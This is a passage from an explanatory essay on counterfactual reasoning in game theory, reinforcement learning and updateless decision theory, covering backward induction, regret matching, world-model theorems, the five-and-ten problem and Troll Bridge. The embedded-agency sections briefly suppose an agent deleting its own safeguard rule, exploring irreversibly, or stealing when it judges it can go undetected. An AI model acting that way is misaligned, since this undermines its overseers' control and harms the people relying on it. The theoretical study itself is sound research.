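The closest state has to meet three conditions in this model. Play must reach the point in question, the state must be the actual one if play actually reaches that point, and everyone's strategy from that point on must be the same as in the actual state. So Ann would go on at her second turn in w2, as she would in w1. Only Bob's beliefs about her have changed, and his fear that she might stop is unfounded.

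Halpern reconciles Aumann's and Stalnaker's theorems by adding a fourth condition, that a surprising move must not lead a player to consider possible any later behaviour he had ruled out. Common knowledge of substantive rationality then implies backward induction, which Stalnaker's theorem shows it need not do without the condition. Aumann's theorem covers the special case in which a surprise doesn't change the players' beliefs about later moves at all.

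Stalnaker's reading seems closer to how people learn about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes his view that other agents' acts are, like chance events and natural disasters, just facts about an uncertain world. On this view, Bob should treat an unexpected move by Ann like any other unexpected evidence. In Aumann's alternative, common knowledge of rationality is restored after every deviation, without outside help. Samet (1997), in *Counterfactuals in Wonderland*, made fun of this by comparing it to Humpty Dumpty, who is certain that he will never fall off his wall but adds that, if he did, the King's men would pick him up again in a minute.

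However, Balkenborg and Winter found in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that, in Aumann's framework, backward induction requires each player to know only that the others are rational at later points in the game. Bob can decide that Ann's first move was a blunder and still expect her next one to be rational. Pacuit and Roy also describe a compromise that had become the dominant view by 2012, in which players keep believing in one another's rationality until they receive information that contradicts it. This policy is reasonable, but a player could abandon it without making a logical error.

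### Strategies built from hypotheses

Halpern's model still gives each player a complete strategy in every state. This is awkward for a reductive theory, because a strategy already includes counterfactuals about moves that never happen. Samet (1993) made this complaint in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, using a game of two moves. Alice can stop, which gives both players 2, or let Bob choose between 1 each and 3 each. Suppose she stops because Bob would choose 1 each.

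A standard model can represent this with a single state, in which Bob never gets a turn. In that state, Bob chooses neither 1 each nor 3 each. Yet the model counts "if Bob got a turn, he would choose 1 each" as true and the corresponding statement about 3 each as false. Nothing that happens in the state accounts for this difference, which the theorist stipulated. For the same reason, the model can't express the natural explanation of Alice's choice, that she expects Bob to act irrationally if he gets a turn.

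Samet's own model specifies only the players' actual moves in each state and builds their strategies from their hypotheses. For any supposition, a rule maps a player's present state of mind to the one he thinks he would have if the supposition were true. The new state of mind must be compatible with the supposition. If he already considered the supposition possible, his state of mind doesn't change. Bob's strategy of going on, for instance, is his hypothesis that if he got a turn, he would know that he was going on.

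In this model, common knowledge of rationality is compatible with any equilibrium path, including those that backward induction rules out. To derive backward induction, Samet needs hypotheses about hypotheses. In the centipede game, Ann must suppose that if she went on, Bob would choose rationally. She must also suppose that he would then suppose that if he went on, she would choose rationally. The general version of this condition, which Samet calls common hypothesis of node rationality, depends only on the hypotheses of the player who moves first.

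He also proves that the same condition implies a common hypothesis that, if play ever left the backward induction path, not all the players would be rational. This makes the puzzle about Bob's turn much less paradoxical, because Ann can suppose both that she would have been irrational to go on and that everybody would choose rationally from then on. In *Behavioural versus Habitual Rationality and Backward Induction*, Clausing makes a related distinction between "behavioural" and "habitual" rationality. Common knowledge of behavioural rationality does not lead to backward induction, but enough knowledge of habitual rationality does.

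Samet's approach suits a physical account fairly well. The moves are events, and a player's hypotheses depend only on his actual state of mind, so those hypotheses could in principle be facts about his brain. But in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, Halpern (1999) showed that a standard counterfactual operator and a knowledge operator can together capture hypothetical knowledge, a reduction Samet had thought impossible. Samet's approach therefore still uses counterfactuals, although it places them in the players' minds.

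### When nobody sees a surprising move

In a one-shot game, the players choose at the same time, so no player has to interpret another's unexpected move. Theorists usually take common knowledge of rationality to imply that players choose only rationalisable strategies, roughly those left after repeatedly deleting strategies that are never a best reply. Eduardo Zambrano showed in 2004 that this need not follow if we evaluate counterfactuals as Stalnaker and Lewis do. On their account, we decide whether a player is rational by looking at what she believes in the closest world where she chooses differently, and her beliefs about the other players may be different in that world. Zambrano recovered the usual result by adding assumptions about those beliefs.

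Bonanno uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how much can depend on such beliefs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose Player 1 cooperates and believes that Player 2 does too, but also believes that, supposing she defects, he defects as well. She then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she is content to cooperate.

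The logic of belief revision allows this combination of beliefs, but Stalnaker and others rule it out because the players in such a game choose independently, so Player 1's switching to defection would not change what Player 2 does. If Player 1 holds Player 2's choice fixed, she expects 3 from defecting and should defect. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, with another player in place of the oracle. Bonanno states independence as a separate restriction on a player's beliefs, which makes clear that it doesn't follow from defining rationality as doing what is best given one's beliefs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) points out that Aumann, Stalnaker, Samet, Halpern and Zambrano had all kept the other players' strategies fixed when one player switches, and then drops that assumption.

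### Payoffs as choices

Brian Skyrms, in *Subjunctive Conditionals and Revealed Preference* (1998), doubted that the disputed counterfactuals are always meaningful. He interpreted payoffs strictly as revealed preferences, which means that a player's payoffs describe her choices rather than some feeling behind them. In what he calls the classical model, the logic of backward induction is valid but uses no subjunctive conditionals, and the relevant ones don't make sense. In his "limits of reality" model, they do make sense, but backward induction is valid only under special assumptions.

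The centipede game suggests why revealed preference could have this effect. If Ann's payoffs of 4 and 3 at her second turn just mean that she chooses to stop there, then a player who goes on has different payoffs and is in a different game, rather than being an irrational Ann. We can't ask what Ann would do after acting against her payoffs, because nothing she did would count as acting against them.

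But this makes it harder to say what the payoffs describe. If Ann stops at her first turn, she never makes a choice at her second, so the numbers 4 and 3 can't summarise a choice she makes there. They might summarise what she does when she faces the same two options elsewhere, or what she would do if she got a second turn. The first answer assumes that Ann would be the same at the end of a centipede game as she is elsewhere, and the second is a counterfactual. Skyrms may well have removed counterfactuals from the reasoning, but explaining where the payoffs come from still seems to require them.

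### What the game leaves open

Suppose we describe the game in w1 in purely physical terms and add what Ann and Bob know at the start. Ann presses a button marked "stop", a machine pays out 2 to each player, and the wiring determines what any other sequence of presses would have paid. This description doesn't determine whether Bob would be rational to stop at his turn. It fits both a Bob who would dismiss an unexpected press as a slip and a Bob who would lose confidence in Ann, since both have the same machine, payoffs and initial knowledge, and neither gets a turn.

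We could work out which of them Bob is from a description of his brain. We might use McCarthy and Hayes's method, cut the nerves from his eyes, and feed in the signals he would receive if Ann had gone on. His response would show how this Bob revises his beliefs, though not how a rational player ought to, and it would also depend on what else he knew. If he knew Ann's physics well enough to be certain that she would stop, he might distrust his eyes and keep all his beliefs about her. To get an answer about Ann's next move, we would first have to decide which beliefs he would keep after the surprise, which is what Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about.

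## Learning to play well without modelling untaken actions, 2000 to 2026

Everyone in the dispute over backward induction assumed that players reason about moves they don't make. Wentworth's argument needs the same assumption, because its fourth step is that a player has to compare options to choose. But biologists use game theory to explain how animals fight over food without assuming that the animals reason about the payoffs.

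The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the standard example, the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and a Dove retreats as soon as the other one attacks. An injury costs C, which is more than V. If V is 2, C is 4 and every animal starts with a fitness of 1 (roughly, its expected number of offspring), an animal's fitness is as follows:

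| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 |

Each animal inherits one behaviour and never considers the other. If a fifth of the population are Hawks, a Hawk has an average fitness of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and a Dove 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, so the population average is 1.92. In the usual model, the replicator dynamics, each type's share is multiplied every generation by its fitness divided by the population average. Hawks therefore make up 0.2 × 2.4/1.92 = 25% of the next generation and 30% of the one after. Their share keeps rising until half the animals are Hawks and both types have a fitness of 1.5. Two rational players who each chose Hawk with probability one half would be in a Nash equilibrium, and the population reaches the same proportions without any reasoning.

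Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare mutants can't spread among those who follow it. A mutant must do worse than the established strategy when playing against that strategy, or, if they do equally well, it must do worse than the established strategy when playing against other mutants. A theorist who applies this test asks what would happen to a mutant, but the animals don't have to. The results of the alternative behaviour are what actually happens to other animals in the same population.

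However, selection does not favour one move over another at a point that play never reaches. Suppose that reluctant kidnappers and parents inherit their strategies, and that every family pays. A kidnapper who would shoot the child after a refusal does as well as one who would release the child, so their proportions can drift. No strategy with an unreached move passes Maynard Smith's test for evolutionary stability, because a mutant that differs only at that move does as well as everybody else.

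Mutation can supply the missing pressure. Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, showed that in games of perfect information the backward induction equilibrium is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when populations are large and mutations rare. He assumed that the expected number of mutations per generation stays above some fixed level, a condition that *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* later removed. In the ransom game, a few mutant parents refuse to pay, and reluctant kidnappers who shoot then do worse than those who release the child. Once kidnappers who shoot are rare enough, refusal spreads and kidnapping stops being worthwhile. The mutants play the same role as the mistakes in Selten's trembling-hand model, except that their refusals actually occur in the population.

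### Regret matching

A single player can also learn from experience. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave a rule that needs no forecast of what anybody will do. It leads to a kind of equilibrium that Aumann had introduced in 1974. Imagine a referee who picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities known to everyone, and privately tells each player only his or her own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying, provided that the others obey. In symbols, for any instruction j and any alternative k,

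Σ ψ(s) × [u(k, others' actions in s) − u(j, others' actions in s)] ≤ 0,

where ψ(s) is the probability of combination s, u is the player's payoff, and the sum runs over the combinations in which the player's instruction is j. In the Hawk-Dove game, the referee might toss a coin and tell one player to be the Hawk and the other the Dove. The Hawk gets 3 and would get 2 by disobeying. The Dove gets 1 and would get 0. They average 2 each, which is better than the 1.5 they get by choosing independently. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, namely one in which the players' instructions are independent of each other.

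Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, regret matching, works as follows. After each round, the player takes all the past rounds in which she played her latest action and calculates how much more she would have earned in them with some other action. She divides this by the number of rounds played so far. If the result is positive, it is her regret, and she switches to the other action with a probability proportional to it. Otherwise she repeats herself. Here are four rounds in which Ann plays Hawk, with the probability of switching set at a tenth of the regret:

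| Round | Bob plays | Ann gets | Dove would have paid | Ann's regret so far | Chance she plays Dove next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hawk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | Dove | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Hawk | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 3.3% |
| 4 | Hawk | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 5% |

If she plays Dove in round 5 and Bob plays Hawk again, she gets 1, whereas she would have got 0 with Hawk. She doesn't regret playing Dove, so she plays it again.

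If all the players follow this rule, the frequencies of the combinations of actions converge, with probability one, to the set of correlated equilibria. The proof relies on the fact that Ann's regret is the sum in the definition above, with observed frequencies in place of the referee's probabilities, so regrets shrink to zero exactly when play approaches correlated equilibrium. Play needn't settle on any one equilibrium. It also needn't approach a Nash equilibrium, because the players have all seen the same history, which can coordinate their actions much as the referee would.

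Ann doesn't need to know Bob's payoffs or why he acts as he does. She does represent an action she didn't take, but only in hindsight. The "Dove would have paid" column is clearly counterfactual, and she can fill it in because she knows her own payoff table and saw Bob's move. She also assumes that playing Dove would not have changed any of Bob's moves, including those in later rounds, which is the independence assumption from the prisoner's dilemma.

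In games with several moves, a player's past play can be revised in many ways, and a learner may regret not having made some of these revisions but not others. Morrill's *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2022) develops an account of rationality based on regret and finds that the choice of revisions to consider makes an important practical difference. So a theorist who judges players by hindsight still has to specify which alternatives count.

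### Trying things instead of imagining them

A year later the same authors got rid of the counterfactual column. The player in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* knows only which actions she has and what she has been paid. She doesn't know her own payoff table, or even how many other players there are. To estimate her regret for playing Hawk, she replaces what Dove would have paid in the Hawk rounds with what Dove did pay when she played it:

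1/t × [Σ (p(Hawk)/p(Dove)) × payoff in each Dove round − Σ payoff in each Hawk round].

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and the p's are her probabilities of choosing each action in a given round. A negative result counts as zero.

In the four rounds above, Ann never played Dove, so the first sum is empty and the estimate is (0 − 3)/4, which counts as no regret. She would keep playing Hawk indefinitely, although Dove would have earned her a total of 5 over those rounds and Hawk earned her only 3. The procedure therefore has to make her try every action at random now and then.

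Suppose she plays ten rounds, choosing Hawk with probability 0.8 and Dove with probability 0.2 each time. She plays Hawk eight times, against six Hawks and two Doves, and earns 6 in total. She plays Dove twice, against a Hawk both times, and earns 1 each time. Since she was four times as likely to choose Hawk, each Dove payoff counts four times, for a total of 8. Her estimated regret is (8 − 6)/10 = 0.2. With the payoff table, she could have calculated that Dove would have earned 10 in the Hawk rounds, so her true regret is 0.4. If Bob had played Dove in one of her two Dove rounds, her estimate would have been 0.6. The errors average out over many rounds, and any distribution of play that the procedure approaches in the long run is again a correlated equilibrium.

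The formula divides by the probability of playing Dove, so it is undefined for an action that Ann is certain not to take. Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's formula failed in the same case. The original regret matching doesn't need random trials, because the payoff table already lists what Ann would have got from playing Dove.

A deterministic machine can carry out the trials with a pseudo-random number generator. Their timing must be unrelated to what Bob is about to do. If Ann tries Dove only when Bob looks tired, she learns how Dove does against a tired Bob. The method amounts to Shmi's proposal to ask what happens in similar setups, and the random timing makes the setups similar enough.

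Much of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them, works in the same way. A model-free method learns which actions pay without learning to predict what they lead to. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, the program stores a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After taking a, receiving a reward r and arriving in situation s′, it makes the adjustment

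Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in s′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the speed of learning and γ the weight of later rewards. The program values an action it isn't taking by the number left over from the times it did take it.

Suppose such a program plays the reluctant kidnapper, with α at 1/2 and every number starting at 0. At first every family pays, so its number for kidnapping rises to 2.5, then 3.75, and on towards 5. Its numbers for shooting and releasing after a refusal stay at 0, because it adjusts them only after a refusal. When a family finally refuses, the two numbers are tied and the program happens to shoot, which brings it −10 and lowers the number for shooting to −5. It releases the child at the next refusal and at every later one, because it has learned from the result of shooting.

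Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best actions only if the program keeps trying every action in every situation. A large neural network can use similar situations to make estimates about one it has never encountered, but those estimates may be badly wrong. The false beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium likewise survive because nobody tries the other move.

An agent can learn to play well without working out the consequences of its untaken actions. It may store a single number for each of them, and some model-free methods don't store even that, but make an action more likely after it has turned out better than usual. However, this kind of learning requires someone to take the bad actions. A population can survive the loss of some mutants, and a program can keep learning after losing a few thousand games, but the parents in the ransom game can't learn by trial and error because they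 have one child and one decision.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that agents that can achieve many different goals must contain a model of their environment. Ann and the kidnapping program each had only one goal.

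The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent is a fixed, deterministic rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem assumes that for each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

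Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. Agents that succeed more often, or at longer tasks, allow better estimates.

The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose that each pull of a lever opens a door with probability P = 0.3, and the door then closes again. We give the agent a goal it can achieve either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or by pressing a blue button and having the door open more than k times. The button it presses shows which result it is better placed to achieve. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so when k is 2 a perfect agent presses blue. The chance of at most three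 is 65%, so when k is 3 it presses red. Because the agent switches at 3, we estimate P as (3 − 1/2)/10 = 0.25. With a hundred pulls, it switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295.

No similar method works for an agent that cares only about the next step. To have the best chance of opening the door in one step, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not whether that chance is 30% or 90%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, place no limits on the probabilities.

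They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 random steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. For agents trained on only 500 steps, the errors at those depths were 0.171 and 0.155. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method still worked well on average. However, these agents were built to plan with an explicit model of the environment. The recovery method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the method, but it is not evidence that a model-free learner acquires a model.

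The theorem applies to model-free learners that are good enough, but they "contain" a model only in a weak sense. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. McCarthy's program that played noughts and crosses from a table would be in the same position if its table covered enough goals. We could calculate from the table what follows each action, though the program never does. The calculation also depends on what the agent would do if we gave it each of a long list of goals. We can find this out for a program by running it on all of them. An animal that pursues one goal in its life leaves no such record, and the claim that it would succeed at the others is itself a counterfactual.

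### Extensions and objections in 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state. He also showed that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough for deterministic agents.

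Cifuentes points out that the extension to hidden states is odder than it sounds, because it covers even agents that observe nothing. The goals refer to the true state, so such an agent can achieve one without knowing it. After choosing its first action, the agent can do no better than act at random until the goal is achieved, which is good enough because the goals have no deadline. It uses its knowledge of the world only in that first choice. Cifuentes thinks the result might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

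Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is nearly as good as possible at everything. They prove that for any imperfect deterministic agent without memory, and any failure rate below 100%, some long enough goal makes the agent do worse than that rate allows. Small shortfalls compound, so if an agent achieves some step 99% as often as it could, it succeeds less than half as often as it could on a goal that requires 69 such steps.

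This is consistent with Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum length and use only n of the goals in their proof, but it makes "general" agents look rarer. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals that depend only on the lever must have an accurate estimate for the lever, but it may be badly wrong about everything else. Their algorithm certifies the estimate by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

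A third extension, Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), requires good performance only on average over a set of tests, so the recovered model is also accurate on average. Nayebi shows that agents that can't see the whole state need a memory that distinguishes histories with different prospects to perform well. But he notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, an agent whose goals have never depended on how a kidnapper responds to refusal need not model that response.

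### Is a model of each action's effects counterfactual reasoning?

A model like the one Richens and colleagues recover gives the probability of each next state for every action in every state, whether or not the agent ever takes that action there. This is all the agent needs to choose an action. The parents could look up "refuse" and see how likely the kidnapper is to shoot. If they then pay, the entry they looked up describes something that never happens, so in that sense they have reasoned with a counterfactual.

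*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the word "counterfactual" broadly. It ranks counterfactual reasoning above prediction and planning, giving the example of someone who sees that jumping into water would be a disaster if the water weren't there. A good enough model of jumping can handle that case without a separate method for counterfactuals, because "no water" is another state.

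Judea Pearl draws a stricter distinction between interventions and counterfactuals, using "counterfactual" only for what would have happened on a particular occasion, given what did happen. Suppose you may open one of two doors and never see behind the other. In one version of the game, a coin toss decides which door has a prize behind it. In another, the toss decides whether both doors have prizes or neither does. Each door wins half the time in both versions, so the same model of what follows each action fits both. But if you open the left door and find nothing, the right door would have won in the first version and not in the second. You can't find out which version you are in, however many times you play.

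Nayebi proves that even a perfect record of the probabilities of each action's outcomes does not, in general, determine what two different actions would have led to on the same occasion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that larger neural networks won't remove this ambiguity, and that a model without justification for the assumptions needed to resolve it should report its uncertainty rather than a single confident answer.

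Only one of Ann's two learning rules uses a counterfactual about a particular round. Regret matching uses the payoff Dove would have given her in round 3, given that Bob played Hawk. Under the later procedure, Ann never learns that payoff. She estimates only an average over many rounds, which is enough for play to approach equilibrium.

Nayebi allows an exception when each state and action lead to exactly one next state. A model of what will happen is then also a model of what would have happened. But the exception requires the agent to see the whole state, so it doesn't cover every deterministic agent. Both door games could be fully deterministic, with the past fixing how the coin lands, and the exception still wouldn't apply to a player who can't see the coin.

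In all these theorems, the state and the action are separate inputs, and the agent can take any action in any state. This in effect makes McCarthy and Hayes's cut, which puts the agent outside its environment. But if the agent is a deterministic part of the world, a complete description of the state includes the agent and determines what it will do. The model's entries for the other actions then describe transitions that cannot occur, so even a player who saw everything could not fill them in from data about that exact state.

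## Programs that reason about their own actions, 2009 to 2019

A program that can read its own source code is a simple example of an agent whose model of the world includes itself. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed that such a program should choose by working out what follows if its algorithm gives each possible output, an approach now known as updateless decision theory. Since the algorithm gives only one output, this seems to require counterfactuals. In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev found a way to compare the outputs using only ordinary mathematical proofs, and described it in the forum post *What a reduction of "could" could look like*.

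In Slepnev's set-up, the world is a program that runs the agent and returns a payoff. Nothing in it is random, and the agent can read the source code of both the world and itself. It chooses in two steps:

1. Look for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I output a, the payoff is u".
2. Find the proved statement with the highest u, and output its a.

The "if" here is only a material conditional. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. The agent can prove that the payoff is $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both. The proofs rely only on the fact that both runs return the same answer, not on how the agent works. The agent therefore takes one box.

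Material conditionals seemed useless for comparing actions, because any conditional that begins "if the agent takes this action" is true when the agent doesn't take it. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem by using only the conditionals it can prove, which are far fewer than the true ones. If it could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both yields a trillion dollars. That would be the highest payoff it had found, so it would take both boxes after proving that it wouldn't. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take both boxes, provided that its axioms prove only truths and the proofs involved are short enough for it to find.

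Slepnev hoped that results like this might someday remove the need for separate theories of counterfactuals. A reductive account could use such results, because the program contains only code and proofs, with no possible worlds or ranking of worlds by similarity. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* described the agent as controlling a program that takes no inputs and whose output is already determined.

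A commenter on Slepnev's post showed why the difference between truth and proof matters. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, but the agent relies on a module that estimates how likely statements are to be true instead of searching for proofs. A malicious module gives 99% to "if I take action 1, the payoff is 1" and to "if I take action 2, the payoff is 5". The agent takes action 2, and both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. Checking the statements against what happened would therefore never reveal the problem. Slepnev admitted that his method explained only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent that used it to reason about another agent would "fail miserably".

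### The five-and-ten problem

Small changes to the search can make the agent fail at the easiest decision imaginable. It may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a version of this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their agent works like this:

- It spends a long time looking for a proof of "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
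- If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

The world pays the agent the value of the bill it takes. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes $5, even though it seems obvious that no such proof exists and that the agent will take $10.

The culprit is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. With □ standing for "it is provable that",

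□(□P → P) → □P.

According to Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. This may be surprising, since the statement only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P. So if S is provable, P is provable. We are assuming that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so it can now prove "if S is provable, then P". This is equivalent to S, so the system can prove S, and therefore P.

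Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable, and that the search is long enough to find a proof.
2. In P, taking $5 pays more than taking $10, so the agent takes $5.
3. The world pays it $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
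5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of the agent and the world, so the formal system can carry it out.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and takes $5.

This is a spurious proof. It is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take $10. The agent can also prove that taking $10 yields $10. The two results are consistent, and together they imply that the agent won't take $10.

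People can have equally absurd thoughts about actions they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, which does her no harm because she still takes the $10. The program's absurd belief is about the better option, so however long it thinks, it never takes the $10 and never finds out that it was wrong.

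Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, because their agent takes $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and $10 only by default. But an agent that treats both bills alike can fail too. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, keep the first one they can prove, and then take the action with the highest payoff. Suppose such an agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If it could prove that it takes $5, it could prove that taking $10 yields 0, and it would keep 0 without testing 10. It would then compare 5 with 0 and take $5. So if it provably takes $5, it does take $5, and by Löb's theorem it provably takes $5.

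This argument works only because the agent knows the order in which it tests payoffs. If it tests 10 first for both bills, it takes $10. A proof that it won't take $10 would then yield the statement that taking $10 pays 10, which gives it no reason to prefer $5. Slepnev's first agent had similar protection because it looked for the highest payoff it could prove for each action.

### Keeping the agent from knowing what it will do

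One possible repair is to limit the length of the proofs, in the hope that the agent will find the honest ones before any spurious ones. Slepnev came to dislike the limit in his own program, calling it a magic constant that nobody could derive from the decision problem. Spurious proofs can also be short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, he adds a long calculation that the world has to complete before it pays out the better reward. The honest proof must follow this calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it concerns an agent that never triggers it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

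Nesov had worked out a cleverer repair in 2011, and Slepnev published a version of it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it immediately takes that action. This step is called the "chicken rule" because the agent plays chicken with the universe. If it finds no such proof, it proves a payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one.

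In the five-and-ten problem, a spurious proof that taking $10 yields $0, together with the correct proof that it yields $10, would prove that the agent won't take $10. The agent would then take $10, so its axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, the spurious proof can't exist. The agent is still deterministic, and someone using stronger axioms can prove what it will do, but the agent itself can't.

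The rule has several drawbacks. To be sure that no proof exists, Slepnev's agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code. But he also proved that, for his class of agents, only the chicken rule or something equivalent to it, such as testing the best possible payoff first, guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), a forum post in the series that became *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant noted that a program that finds theorems haphazardly might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take $5". That wouldn't trigger the rule, but a spurious proof could still use the result.

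In the same comment thread, Shmi asked why an agent that knows its own action would think about any other. It could examine its algorithm, see that it leads to taking $10, and stop there. Nesov asked what the agent should do if the examination showed that it takes $5. If it stops there, it takes $5. If it would respond by taking $10 instead, an accurate examination could never have shown that it takes $5. Shmi thought this only showed that the agent needed a better way of analysing algorithms. But the agent in the five-and-ten problem analyses its algorithm correctly and takes $5 because of how it uses the result, so a more accurate analysis would not help.

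### Trying the other bill

Real machines can't be certain what they will do, because hardware sometimes fails. But this uncertainty can mislead an agent in the same way as Jack's limousine. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent therefore judges turning right to be terrible, because of the other things a damaged agent would do.

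The agent can do better with random exploration, which uses random trials like those in Hart and Mas-Colell's later procedure, provided that it can't predict when the trials will come. An agent repeatedly choosing between the two bills will then eventually pick up the $10 and find that it is worth $10. But Garrabrant pointed out in the 2018 thread that some experiments can't be repeated, because an exploring agent will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

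Random trials can also give the wrong answer when others can predict the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft once in a thousand nights may go unpredicted or unpunished, so stealing looks profitable whenever the agent tries it. But if the agent learned from this to steal regularly, the interviewer would see that in the code and wouldn't hire the agent. The results of an unpredictable action are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the agent took the same action as a policy.

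In the 2018 thread, a commenter called Gurkenglas suggested keeping only an infinitesimal probability of each action, too small to matter in practice. Garrabrant answered that this amounts to giving the agent "access to a causal counterfactual that you constructed". The suggestion works if the random bits affect only the agent's action. The agent then needs no theory of counterfactuals, but only because the designer has supplied one by deciding where the agent ends and the rest of the world begins, as McCarthy and Hayes did when they cut an automaton's output line.

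Garrabrant gave an example to show that the designer can get this boundary wrong. An agent and its twin run the same code. Each can take a $5 or a $10 bill, and both get nothing unless they take the same one. Suppose the agent disregards any proof about its own action because there is always a small chance that it will do something else. It may still prove that its twin takes $5. It can then prove both that taking $10 earns $10, because the twin will match it, and that taking $10 earns nothing, because the twin takes $5. If the agent takes $5 whenever its proofs conflict, a proof that the twin takes $5 leads both to take $5, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. Gurkenglas replied that random bits in both programs would block the proof that they always match.

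### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule prevents the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but not every argument of this kind. Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which Demski explains in the post *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, worth +10, or wade through a stream, worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly anyone thinks that arithmetic is inconsistent, so the bridge should be safe.

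The agent looks for the highest payoff that it can prove for each action. But it can also prove that crossing yields −10, as follows:

1. Suppose that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and that it crosses anyway.
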